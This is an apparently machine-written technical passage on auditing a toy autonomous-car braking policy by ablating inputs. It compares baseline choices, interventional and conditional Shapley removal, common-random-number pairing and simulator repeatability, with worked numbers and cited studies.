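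| Was the score or the lamp more responsible for this braking? | Probabilistic Causal Impact | 0.515 and 0.390, with the suspects, witnesses, alternative values and model of chance |

Some questions need to be clarified before they can be matched to a row of the table. "Would the car have hit the pedestrian with a dead detector?" could be about any drive that starts this way or only about the recorded drive, in which the pedestrian happened to jump back. The auditor has to decide whether to take that jump as given.

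## Deciding what zero stands for

A pedestrian score of 0 means that the detector scanned the road and found nobody, a speed of 0 means that the car is standing still, and a gap of 0 means that an obstacle is against the bumper. Setting the gap to 0 in the logged frame removes the −1 that 20 metres contributed, so the sum rises from 2.6 to 3.6 and the probability of braking from 0.931 to 0.973. This shows only that the policy is more likely to brake when the obstacle is against the bumper than when it is 20 metres away. An engineer who took the result for "the policy without gap information" would wrongly conclude that the information makes the car slightly less likely to brake.

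Setting all four inputs to zero also describes a specific situation rather than a blank input. A stationary car has its bumper against an obstacle, its brake lamp off and no pedestrian in sight. The policy brakes in this situation with probability 0.047.

The value that replaces an input is called its baseline, and zero is one of several options. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the same comparison as the zeroed run, under the name Occlusion-1, and describes zero as "reasonable, although arbitrary". It justifies zero on the grounds that a network outputs exactly zero for an all-zero input if its layers have no constant terms and its activation functions pass through the origin, and that real networks often come close. The braking policy has a constant term of −3, so this argument does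 not support a zero baseline for it.

### Zero in whose units?

Engineers commonly rescale inputs before training by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the pedestrian score has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the training log. The policy then receives z = (s − 0.15)/0.3, and its formula becomes

probability of braking = sigmoid(−2.4 + 1.2z + 2L + 0.1v − 0.05d)

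Rescaling the score doesn't change the policy's outputs. The logged score of 0.9 becomes z = 2.5, and the sum is still 2.6. But setting z to 0 sets the raw score to 0.15. The sum becomes −0.4 and the probability of braking 0.401, compared with 0.269 for a raw score of 0. The decision effect shrinks from −0.662 to −0.530 only because the zero was applied after rescaling. To reproduce a raw score of 0, the engineer has to set z to −0.5.

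The problem is worse for the lamp. If the lamp is lit in a fifth of the training frames, a zero in standardised units means it is one-fifth lit, which never happens in a real car. The policy still returns 0.731 for this input.

Published experiments have the same problem. Ancona and colleagues scaled their images of handwritten digits so that −1 was background and 1 was a pen stroke. Setting a pixel to zero therefore turned it mid-grey, halfway between the two.

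### Six ways to take the score away

We can compare the alternatives using a small training log of 100 frames, all with a speed of 10 and a gap of 20. The scores are rounded to two values to keep the arithmetic short. Their mean is 0.15 and their standard deviation is 0.3, as above.

| | Lamp off | Lamp lit |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 74 frames | 6 frames |
| Score 0.75 | 6 frames | 14 frames |

Let f(s) be the probability of braking when the other inputs keep their logged values, so that f(s) = sigmoid(−1 + 4s).

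Setting the input to raw zero gives f(0) = 0.269. Anyone can repeat this calculation without access to the training data, and for this input, zero corresponds to a real event in which the detector detects no one.

Replacing the score with its mean gives f(0.15) = 0.401. This removes only the score's deviation from its average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes this distinction for attention heads, which are components of a language model. Zeroing a head removes both its average output and its deviation from that average, while substituting the mean removes only the deviation. In the braking frame, the score contributes 3.6, made up of an average part of 0.6 and a deviation of 3.0. One weakness of using the mean is that no frame in the log has a score of 0.15. Another is that an input looks important when its value is unusual. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that the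 variable with the largest attribution may simply be the one furthest from the baseline. A frame with an average score would show no effect.

Marginal sampling draws replacement scores from the whole log, regardless of the other inputs, and averages the outputs: 0.8 × f(0) + 0.2 × f(0.75) = 0.8 × 0.269 + 0.2 × 0.881 = 0.391. It uses only scores that occur in the log. The result differs from f(0.15), the output at the average score, because the sigmoid is curved.

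A draw conditional on the other inputs takes replacement scores only from frames that resemble the current one. The lamp is lit, and 14 of the 20 frames with a lit lamp have a score of 0.75, so the result is 0.3 × 0.269 + 0.7 × 0.881 = 0.697. The policy receives only combinations of inputs that appeared in training. However, because the lamp partly predicts the score, the effect shrinks to −0.234. If the other inputs determined the score completely, the draw would return the original value and the effect would be zero, however heavily the formula weights the score.

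A learned constant is the proposal of Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They look for the single value a\* that does the least damage over a whole set of inputs:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the output with s = a and the output with s intact

For a sigmoid policy and the usual logarithmic loss, the best constant is the one that leaves the average probability of braking over the log unchanged. That average is 0.205, which requires a score of 0.267, and f(0.267) = 0.517.

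Li and Janson justify the method by distinguishing two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information that the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the case as a different one or gives it a contradiction that never occurred in training. Setting the score to 0 is spoofing, because the policy takes a 0 to mean that the road is clear. They prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less average damage than a\*. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and no constant does less average damage than the best one. Any extra damage from using zero or the mean is therefore due to spoofing.

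They measured that extra damage in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences where it has to complete "Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the loss under the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero, 33.0% of the loss under the mean and 17.7% of the loss under random resampling. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing was therefore a side effect of using zero. This result applies only partly to a braking policy, because a detector score of 0 has an agreed meaning, unlike a zero inside a network. The optimal constant is harder to interpret for the policy, since a score of 0.267 doesn't describe any event on the road and changes whenever the log does.

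The last alternative removes the pedestrian from the scene instead of setting an input directly. The quantity is then P(brake | do(no pedestrian)), and the detector and the gap sensor recompute their values. If the next object ahead is 80 metres away and the detector now returns 0, the sum is −3 + 0 + 2 + 1 − 4 = −4, and the probability of braking is 0.018. Without the pedestrian, the lamp was probably off too, which lowers the probability to 0.002. The inputs are consistent with one another, and the event is easy to understand. But the run no longer isolates the effect of the score, because the gap has also changed. This method also requires a simulator or a convincing way to edit images. Tests of driving systems have both zeroed the features that describe another road user and erased objects from camera images.

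| Replacement for the score | Formula | Probability of braking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw zero | f(0) | 0.269 | −0.662 |
| Mean | f(average s) | 0.401 | −0.530 |
| Marginal draw | average of f(s) over the log | 0.391 | −0.540 |
| Conditional draw | average of f(s) over frames with the same other inputs | 0.697 | −0.234 |
| Optimal constant | f(a\*) | 0.517 | −0.414 |
| Pedestrian removed, lamp still lit | policy run on recomputed inputs | 0.018 | −0.913 |

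### Combinations the policy never met

Setting the score to zero while the gap sensor still detects something 20 metres ahead makes the inputs disagree. This is only mildly unusual in the small log, where 6 of the 20 frames with a lit lamp have a score of 0. But if the car had a second camera with its own pedestrian score, a frame with 0 from one camera and 0.9 from the other might never occur in training. A four-term formula would still behave predictably on such a frame, but training doesn't directly constrain a neural network's output there. The difference between the two runs would then mix the policy's reliance on the score with the effect of giving it an unfamiliar input.

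Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show how misleading the confusion can be. An image classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction flipped to "healthy", although the tumour was still in view. The errors leaned consistently towards "healthy", so averaging over more scans would not have removed them. The usual name for this distortion is missingness bias, and its usual measure compares how often the model predicts each class on masked and on intact inputs:

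missingness bias = KL(class frequencies on masked inputs ‖ class frequencies on intact inputs)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies match and grows as they separate.

The measure is based on the assumption that masking should leave the average output unchanged. That is reasonable for random patches of a scan, but not for a pedestrian score. A score of zero means nobody is there, so a policy that receives zero in every frame should brake less often. Zeroing the score in all 100 frames of the small log lowers the average probability of braking from 0.205 to 0.092.

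Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a remedy that takes little compute. It leaves the model frozen and fits a linear correction to its outputs, so that predictions on masked inputs match those on intact inputs as closely as possible. On medical images, text and tables, MCal matched or beat methods that take more compute, such as retraining. The drawback for an audit is that the correction learns to undo changes caused by masking, including some that reflect the reliance the engineer wants to measure. An engineer who used MCal would also be testing the corrected policy instead of the one in the car.

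More realistic replacements don't fully solve the problem either. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored image baselines on how much information they removed, measured by the fall in the classifier's outputs, and on how unusual the resulting image was, measured by its distance from the nearest ordinary image in the network's internal features. None of the common baselines did well on both, because those that removed information effectively made the image unlike anything the network had seen, while those that kept the image ordinary left information in it. The braking example shows the same trade-off, since the conditional draw produces only familiar frames but does so by letting the lamp reveal part of the score. Picard and colleagues improved the compromise by generating a baseline image for each network that leaves the network's last hidden layer close to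 zero.

### Absent, or present with the value zero

A baseline has to be a valid input, so the model cannot distinguish a placeholder for a missing feature from a real feature with the same value, as Ancona and colleagues point out. A score of 0 might come from a dead cable, a detector that failed to recognise somebody, or an empty road, and the policy treats all three as an empty road.

The choice of what zero stands for matters most in the frames that investigators care about. Suppose the detector missed the pedestrian, so the log has s = 0 with the lamp lit, a speed of 10 and a gap of 20. The car brakes with probability 0.269, whereas a score of 0.9 would have given 0.931. Because the score is already zero, zeroing it has a decision effect of exactly 0. The missing score was the main reason the car was unlikely to brake, but a reader could take the zero effect to mean that the score played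 no part in the failure. A useful comparison here has to raise the score.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a close parallel in medicine. It studied classifiers for three kinds of medical image, including oesophageal manometry, a recording of pressure in the gullet. Disease can show up in these recordings as an absence of the normal pressure waves, so an all-zero baseline looks like the disease. The paper used Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by the model's average sensitivity to that pixel along the path from the baseline to the image. Where the disease is visible, that difference is zero, so those pixels get no attribution.

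They therefore propose a stricter requirement, semantic missingness. A baseline must give the model no evidence for the disease, be a plausible image, and stay close to the image under study. The natural candidate is a healthy version of the same patient's scan, so they trained generative models to produce one. Replacing the all-zero baseline with these images reduced the share of the explanation that fell outside the region marked as diseased, at best from 0.85 to 0.72 for manometry, from 0.92 to 0.85 for chest X-rays, and from 0.65 to 0.60 for brain scans. The better baseline helped, but most of the explanation still lay outside the marked region in all three cases.

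In one of their experiments, they implanted a tumour-shaped object in half of a set of healthy brain scans. The untouched scans showed exactly what those images would look like without the object, so they didn't need a generative model to produce the baseline. The explanations got gradually worse as the baseline moved from the exact scan towards all zeros. A driving simulator can supply the same kind of baseline by rendering a scene with and without the pedestrian. This is the best argument for removing the pedestrian from the scene when the claim is about the pedestrian.

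When the claim is about a broken detector, the designer can remove the ambiguity by adding a fifth input that marks the score as unavailable. Some image models have a mask token for this purpose. The marker works only if training included frames with it switched on. Otherwise, switching it on during an audit would give the policy another input it was never trained on.

### Conditional or interventional removal

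The marginal draw gave 0.391 and the conditional draw 0.697, and researchers have disputed since 2019 which of them correctly represents an unknown input. The dispute grew up around Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a prediction among inputs. It reveals the inputs one at a time, records how far the expected output moves at each step, and averages each input's movement over all possible orders. Inputs not yet revealed need some value in the meantime. If S is the set of revealed inputs and x_S their values, the two options are

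interventional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, other inputs), with the others drawn from their marginal distribution

conditional: v(S) = the same average, with the others drawn from cases that match x_S

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* argues for the interventional version by distinguishing between setting an input and observing it. Conditioning on an observed input also gives information about the other inputs, so the input gets credit for their effects. In the paper's example, a model has two binary inputs that are always equal, and it returns the first. The average output is 1/2. When both inputs are 1, the conditional version moves the expectation to 1 as soon as the second input is known, because it reveals the first. Averaged over the two orders in which the inputs can become known, each input receives 1/4. The interventional version gives 1/2 to the first input and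 nothing to the second, which the model ignores.

The paper also reports tests on linear models. These tests define the correct answer as each coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, and interventional values matched it better. But for a linear model, that product is the interventional Shapley value, so the tests were almost certain to favor interventional values.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, had drawn the opposite conclusion, that treating related inputs as independent can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) provide the fullest evidence for this view in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Their main objection is that interventional removal combines parts of different cases into inputs outside the data manifold, the region of possible inputs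 where real cases lie, and then treats the model's untrained behaviour there as an explanation.

They tested this on synthetic data with a known answer. Each ordinary case had 20 features that were all noisy copies of the same hidden value, and in the outliers the first five features copied the opposite value. A detector identified every outlier correctly, so a good explanation should rank those five features highest. Interventional explanations failed in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two thirds with the most noise, while conditional explanations failed far less often. The detector's outputs showed that the interventional failures occurred because splicing one ordinary case with another often broke the match between features and created an outlier.

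In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict high incomes from census data, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5% of cases, yet the interventional value for sex fell to zero. Conditional values explained the two networks similarly. Whether this counts against interventional removal depends on the question. An engineer tracing a fault would want to know that the adjusted network had stopped responding to the sex input, while someone checking for discrimination would want to know that other inputs now carried the same information. Concealment is more serious when a model relies entirely on a sensitive input for real cases but makes no use of it for spliced ones, because interventional removal then misses even a direct dependence on that input. A braking policy could in principle pass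 a zeroing test in the same way.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional explanations should depend on their use. Loan applicants need to know about the bank's model, so the paper ranked each applicant's features in a model of loan defaults and set the top ones to their means. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster, because the conditional ranking gave credit to features that the model ignored. For a biologist, who needs to know about the disease, the paper simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and explained a sparse model fitted to it. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because it shared credit with related genes that the model had dropped.

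By this standard, a claim about what a braking policy relies on requires interventional removal, and do(s = 0) is interventional by definition. Conditional removal of a single input also hides the policy's reliance on that input when it can be predicted from the others. Frye and colleagues' objection still applies, because an intervention can give the policy inputs that lie off the data manifold.

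Blöbaum and Minorics, who had co-written the case for interventional removal, later tried to meet that objection. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep the intervention but count only realistic inputs:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

where Z is a region that contains the real cases. In practice, a second model estimates whether each spliced input belongs to Z, and the average leaves out those that don't. In the small log, both scores occur with a lit lamp, so nothing drops out and the answer remains 0.391. If no frame combined a lit lamp with a score of 0, only 0.75 would remain, and the answer would be 0.881. The restriction protects against manipulation and against meaningless outputs, but it can't show how the policy reacts to a detector failure that the log never contained.

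Practice is divided between the interventional and conditional versions. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent versions of the widely used TreeSHAP software default to the interventional version. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which deals with learned policies, mainly uses the conditional one. How clear an explanation seems is a poor guide to which version to use. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the variant that analysts rated clearest draws every missing feature independently, which produces even more impossible combinations than the ordinary interventional version.

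### Why a test can't pick the baseline

Ablation, the usual way to test explanations against the model's behaviour, cannot settle the choice of baseline because the test needs a baseline itself. It replaces the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how fast the model's output falls. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the baseline used in the test. They also proved that this happens for a purely linear model. Methods that multiply a feature's value by its weight score best when the test replaces features with zero, while methods that use only the weight score best when it adds random noise.

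Geiger and colleagues found that ablation tests failed a simple check. They took an ordinary explanation and erased everything outside the region that experts had marked as diseased, so it contained no false attributions by construction. If the tests measured medical relevance, replacing the pixels this explanation ranked highest should have produced one of the steepest falls in confidence. It did not do so consistently on any of the three datasets, and the results also varied with the replacement value. The classifiers may have used information outside the marked region, or confidence may have fallen simply because the altered images were so unusual. The experiment could not distinguish between these two possibilities, and Geiger and colleagues stopped treating ablation tests as a measure of quality. An engineer therefore can't choose a baseline for the braking policy by finding the one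 that scores best, and has to choose it based on the claim being made.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among the choices that similar studies often leave implicit. Four steps make that value explicit.

1. State the units. Record whether the zero went in before or after rescaling, and give the value in the sensor's own units. "Raw detector score 0" and "standardised score 0, equal to a raw score of 0.15" are different interventions.

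2. State the real-world event that the value represents. For the score, this might be "the detector works and reports nobody". If no event fits, as with a gap of 0 at 10 metres per second, choose another value. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) gives the same advice for physical quantities such as density, recommending a mean where zero is not admissible. For the gap, a long clear distance is closer to "nothing ahead" than either zero or the mean.

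3. Check how often such inputs occur. Count the training frames that combine the new value with the other inputs. With continuous inputs, measure the distance from the zeroed frame to its nearest neighbour in the training data, and compare it with the same distance for ordinary frames. If there is nothing nearby, the result still describes the program, but it is weak evidence about situations the car will meet.

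4. Report the result under at least two baseline values, and say which conclusions survive the change.

Two baselines can agree simply because their values are nearly the same. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zeroing with mean replacement in seven language models. In five of them, the two methods gave nearly identical patterns of damage, with correlations of at least 0.988, because the average activation was almost zero. In GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Standardising an input makes its mean zero, so the second baseline should stand for a different event from the one zero represents.

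*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) is a useful example of reporting results for both mean and zero replacement. It tests whether disabling the neurons tied to one type of task harms that type in particular. In one comparison, accuracy on the matching tasks fell by 6.2 points with mean replacement and 8.5 with zero replacement. In another, it fell by 8.0 and 6.2 points, respectively. Accuracy on other tasks fell by less than one point throughout. Both methods therefore supported the same conclusion, although the size of the effect differed.

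For the logged frame, the report could read: "With the raw score at 0, meaning a working detector reports nobody, the probability of braking falls from 0.931 to 0.269. With the score at its training mean of 0.15, it falls to 0.401. Of the 20 training frames with a lit lamp, 6 had a score of 0." Both baselines support the conclusion that the policy relies heavily on the score. The stronger claim that the probability would drop below one half without the score holds for both values, but not for the optimal constant, which gives 0.517, or the conditional draw, which gives 0.697.

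## Running the factual and zeroed drives

With the question written down and a replacement value chosen, the engineer has to produce two drives that differ only in the pedestrian score and its consequences. For the small policy, with a raw score of 0 as the replacement, the procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the scene. Record the map, the starting positions and speeds, the software versions and a random seed, which is the number from which the program generates all its random draws.
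2. Drive with all inputs intact. At every step, log the inputs, the probability of braking, the random draw, the action and the positions of other road users.
3. Go back to the same start and the same seed, and drive again. At the chosen steps, overwrite the score with 0 after the detector computes it and before any other software reads it. Log the same quantities.
4. Subtract the factual run from the zeroed run. At the first zeroed step, the difference in the probability of braking is the decision effect. At later steps, it also contains the consequences of earlier differences. For the outcome, count 1 if a run ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't.
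5. Repeat with other seeds and scenes, and average the differences in outcome.

Over M pairs of runs, the estimate is

outcome effect ≈ (1/M) × sum of (collision in zeroed run − collision in factual run)

The measured effect can depend on where the engineer sets the score to zero. Suppose the score feeds both the braking policy and a module that caps the car's speed near pedestrians. Under do(s = 0), both receive 0. If the engineer overwrites only the policy's copy, the car still slows down near pedestrians, and the outcome effect will probably be smaller. That experiment is also valid, but it represents a fault in the cable to the policy rather than in the detector.

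### One frame or the whole drive

The brake lamp lets one braking decision affect the next, as a two-step example shows. The speed stays at 10 and the gap at 20, so their terms cancel and the probability of braking is sigmoid(−3 + 4s + 2L). The score is 0.9 at both steps. The lamp is off at step 1, and it is lit at step 2 if the car braked at step 1.

At step 1, the car brakes with probability 0.646. At step 2, the probability is 0.931 if the lamp is lit and 0.646 if it is not, which gives 0.646 × 0.931 + 0.354 × 0.646 = 0.830 overall. Setting the score to zero at step 1 only lowers the probability of braking at that step to 0.047, and the probability at step 2 to 0.047 × 0.931 + 0.953 × 0.646 = 0.659. The score is back at 0.9 at step 2, so the whole fall of 0.171 at that step comes through the lamp.

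| Steps with s = 0 | Probability of braking at step 1 | Probability of braking at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.646 | 0.830 |
| Step 1 only | 0.047 | 0.659 |
| Step 2 only | 0.646 | 0.190 |
| Both | 0.047 | 0.058 |

The effects of a brief dropout and a dead detector diverge as the drive goes on. After a one-frame dropout, the difference is 0.598 at step 1, 0.171 at step 2 and 0.049 at step 3, and it soon disappears. Each step multiplies it by 0.285, the amount by which a lit lamp raises the probability of braking when the score is 0.9. With a dead detector, the difference grows from 0.598 at step 1 to 0.772 at step 2 and settles at about 0.84.

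An engineer therefore has to decide which fault the zero represents. The single-frame figure of 0.269 is right for a dropout in that frame, but it is more than four times the correct figure for a detector that failed one step earlier, which the table gives as 0.058.

In a real drive, speed and gap also respond to braking. A car that has not braked is faster and closer to the pedestrian, and in this formula both changes make braking more likely. They counteract the lamp's effect, so the two-step figures can't simply be extended to a full drive. Only a closed-loop run, in which the car's actions affect its later inputs, includes the effects of the lamp, speed and gap.

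### Sharing the random draws

As before, the car brakes at each step if the random draw u is below the probability of braking. Suppose the draws are 0.4 at step 1 and 0.7 at step 2. With the score intact, the car brakes at both steps, because 0.4 is below 0.646 and 0.7 is below 0.931. With the score zeroed at step 1 only, 0.4 is above 0.047, so the car doesn't brake and the lamp stays off. The probability of braking at step 2 is then 0.646, which is below the draw of 0.7, so the car doesn't brake there either. With these draws, zeroing the score at step 1 therefore also prevents braking at step 2.

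Over many pairs with shared draws, 17.1% lose the braking at step 2 and none gain it. If each run draws its own random numbers, 28% of pairs lose it and 11% gain it. The net change is the same, but the extra disagreements are noise, so sharing draws usually takes fewer runs to reach the same precision.

Sharing also matters for a second reason when the comparison starts from one recorded run. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, works this out for systems that chain together language-model calls, searches and tool uses before reaching a decision, such as whether to grant credit. Mahale redraws the action at one step from the unchanged policy instead of forcing it to zero, but the problem of what to do with the later steps is the same. There are two ways to define the effect of step k:

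marginal total effect = average outcome with step k redrawn and fresh draws at every later step − recorded outcome

common-random-numbers total effect = average outcome with step k redrawn and the recorded draws at every later step − recorded outcome

Mahale compares them on a chain of four steps, each producing a 0 or a 1. Steps 0 and 2 are coin flips that affect nothing. Step 1 is a coin flip that stands for a decisive search result. Step 3 copies step 1 with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the values from steps 1 and 3. In the recorded run, the four values were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1.

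| Step | Role | Marginal effect | Effect with shared draws | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Decisive | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | No influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Copies step 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Redrawing step 0 changes nothing by itself, but under the marginal definition step 1's coin is then flipped again, and the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing step 1 also lowers the average to 0.5. Mahale proves that steps 0 and 1 have identical marginal effects in every run of this chain, so no threshold on effect size can distinguish them. If the recorded draws are reused instead, step 1 comes out as it did before, and the effect of step 0 is exactly zero.

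The same mistake is easy to make with a car that braked at step 2 of a recorded drive. An engineer might change the radio volume, rerun the drive a thousand times with fresh draws, and find that the car brakes at step 2 in 83% of the runs. Compared with the recording, the change in volume seems to have lowered the chance of braking by 17 points. Using fresh runs for both the original and the changed volume removes the error, but the result then describes drives that start this way in general. To make a claim about the recorded drive, the engineer has to reuse the recorded draws.

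### Why an exact zero proves little

An input with no influence always gets an effect of exactly zero under shared draws, but an input that does have influence can also get exactly zero. In Mahale's chain, step 3 reverses step 1 in about one run in ten (9.7% of 20,000 simulated runs). In those runs the outcome is one half whichever value step 1 takes, because the two halves of the sum swap places. Step 1, the decisive step, therefore gets exactly zero, like the two steps that do nothing, and repeating the calculation with the same recorded draws can't distinguish it from them. The cancellation is exact only because the two paths carry equal weight. When Mahale tried five other weightings, the decisive step's exact zeros disappeared.

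The measured effect can also be zero without any cancellation. If the draws in the braking example are 0.4 and 0.3, and only the score at step 1 is set to zero, the car no longer brakes at step 1 in the zeroed run. It still brakes at step 2 in both runs, because 0.3 is below both 0.931 and 0.646. Comparing only step 2 therefore shows no effect, even though zeroing the score changed what the car did at step 1. This happens in about 43% of pairs, so the logs from steps 2 and 3 of the procedure are worth reading step by step even when the two drives end the same way.

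Mahale's additional check, which takes no extra work, is to report how often the intervention changed anything at the step itself. If a policy always takes the same action, redrawing that action leaves it unchanged, so the resulting zero is a missing measurement. The same applies in a zeroed run to any frame where the detector's output was already 0.

### Direct and mediated effects

The last column of Mahale's table comes from a third kind of run, in which every step after the intervention repeats its recorded action. These runs give the direct effect. Subtracting it from the total effect with shared draws leaves the mediated effect, which is the part caused by changes in later decisions.

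Suppose a collision happens only if the car fails to brake at both steps. With the score intact, the probability of a collision is 0.354 × 0.354 = 0.126. Zeroing the score at step 1 raises it to 0.953 × 0.354 = 0.338, a total effect of 0.212. If the car's action at step 2 is held the same as in the factual run, the only new collisions come from drives in which the car had braked at step 1 but not at step 2. Their probability is 0.598 × 0.069 = 0.041. The remaining 0.171 is the mediated effect. About four fifths of the added risk from a one-frame dropout therefore comes through the lamp, which suggests that the designers should look at the lamp input as well as the detector.

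Pinning can force a policy to take actions it would otherwise rarely take. In Mahale's chain, once step 1 has changed, step 3 would produce its pinned value only one time in ten, so Mahale advises reading the mediated effect there as a bound, not a precise figure. This is less of a problem in the braking example. When zeroing the score removes the braking at step 1, the policy would still take the pinned action at step 2 about 63% of the time.

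Reporting the mediated effect as a share of the total, as the previous paragraphs did with "four fifths", works only when the direct and mediated effects have the same sign. Mahale gives a variant of the chain with a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40, so the total is +0.30 and the mediated "share" is 133%. The effects can easily have opposite signs in driving. A missing score makes the car less likely to brake, which raises the risk of a collision, but a pedestrian who sees that the car isn't slowing may jump back, which lowers it. Reporting both effects with their signs avoids the problem.

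### Why a fixed seed doesn't guarantee a replay

Most random number generators produce a fixed sequence from the seed and return the next number in it on each call. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* why this breaks paired comparisons. Once one run makes an extra call, every later event in that run gets a different number from its counterpart in the other run.

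Suppose the simulator draws a second random number whenever the car brakes, to decide how hard. If the factual run brakes at step 1 and the zeroed run doesn't, the factual run uses the third number in the sequence for its decision at step 2, while the zeroed run uses the second. The two decisions are then unrelated, even though the runs share a seed. In 2.7% of pairs, the zeroed car brakes at step 2 and the factual car doesn't, which can't happen when both runs use the same number for the same decision. An investigator who looked at one of those pairs could conclude that losing the detector had made the car brake. The averages are still correct, as Buffalo and colleagues stress, so the fault is hard to notice in summary figures.

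Their remedy is to compute each draw from the seed and the name of the event:

draw = g(seed, event identifier)

where g is a function that scrambles its inputs into a number that behaves like a random one. The identifier might be "braking decision, step 2". Extra draws elsewhere no longer shift anything. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) had already given separate draws to each decision, by each agent, at each time step in simulations of disease and childbirth, and compared this with a single shared sequence.

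The engineer still has to decide which events count as the same in both runs. Buffalo and colleagues describe a patient who has contact with a health worker at a fixed time, but with a different worker in each scenario. The random draw that determines infection could be tied to the appointment or to the particular pair of people, and the choice changes what the comparison means. In a drive, the draw that determines whether a pedestrian jumps back could be tied to the clock or to the moment the car comes within 10 metres. The zeroed car usually reaches that distance earlier, so the two rules can give different answers for the same recorded drive. Software cannot make this choice, and the engineer should record it.

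A placebo test catches many of these faults. In Buffalo and colleagues' version, a vaccine with no efficacy must leave every simulated person exactly as before. For a braking policy, the engineer can run the zeroing code but overwrite the score with its current value instead of zero. If the two drives differ at all, something other than the score has changed. A perfect match is reassuring but not conclusive, because the placebo doesn't send the car down the new paths that a real zero would.

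When a policy has more than two actions, laying the options end to end makes the results depend on their order and also makes the two runs disagree more often than necessary. Suppose the probabilities of braking, coasting and accelerating are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with the score intact, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 with it zeroed. With the actions in that order, the two runs take the same action 60% of the time, when 80% is possible. Mahale finds that the loss can be larger with more options. In one test with 32 options, shared draws gave 41% agreement when 82% was possible. Mahale recommends maximal coupling, which achieves the highest possible agreement but requires the probabilities from both runs at the moment of the draw. This method does not change the averages, but it can change the answers for individual cases.

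Even with perfectly aligned draws, the simulator may not produce the same run twice. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between CARLA runs with the same starting conditions and history of events. Collisions between road users and a heavy load on the computer were among the main contributors. A simulator that is less repeatable around collisions is least dependable in the runs that matter most for estimating outcome effects. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes the same problem in other robotic systems, where small variations in a neural network's computing time or in message delay can spread through the control loop and change the path.

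The neural network can also introduce variation. Mahale cites an experiment in which a language model answered one prompt 1,000 times with its randomness switched off and produced 80 different answers. The answers varied because the changing load on the server altered how the computer grouped its calculations. A driving policy that runs on shared hardware could vary for the same reason.

The practical response is to run each factual drive twice and count how often the outcome changes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *AETHER* for a simulator that rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions. Between identical runs, the collision outcome changed in 5.1% of episodes for one driving system and 6.1% for another. Mahale's rule is to report no effect smaller than this rate. The rule is sensible for a claim about a single drive, but it seems too strict for an average over many drives,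 because changes in opposite directions largely cancel.

Repeatability also doesn't guarantee that a simulation is right. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, audited a driving benchmark called NAVSIM on one combination of software versions. A planner that received no information about other road users scored 79.6, against 74.0 for a replay of the human driver. A second planner followed the route but also received no information about traffic, and repeating its test reproduced every score exactly. The error came from a numerical routine that turned planned paths into simulated ones. In a set of 32 scenes, a typical plan ended about 20 metres ahead, but the simulated car ended up about 5 kilometres away.

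The benchmark doesn't penalize a violation that also occurs in the human drive. Because the human drive passed through the same faulty routine, the benchmark ignored nearly all violations of road and lane rules. With the routine bypassed, the blind planner scored 13.3 and the human 88.9. Paired runs carry the same risk, because subtracting one result from the other removes shared noise but can also hide shared bugs. A planner with its view of traffic removed is a useful test case for any simulator, because if it does well, the simulator can't measure reliance on traffic inputs.

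### Replaying a log

For a real recorded drive, the easiest zeroed run keeps all other road users on their recorded paths. Only the car under test behaves differently, and the others don't react to the change.

Li and colleagues measured the resulting distortion. They ran four driving systems through 656 paired episodes, once with replayed traffic and once with vehicles that brake when something blocks their way. Collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 to 9. Nearly all the collisions that disappeared were rear-end crashes, in which a replayed vehicle drove into a car that had slowed down or left its recorded path. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139, a change that could be due to chance.

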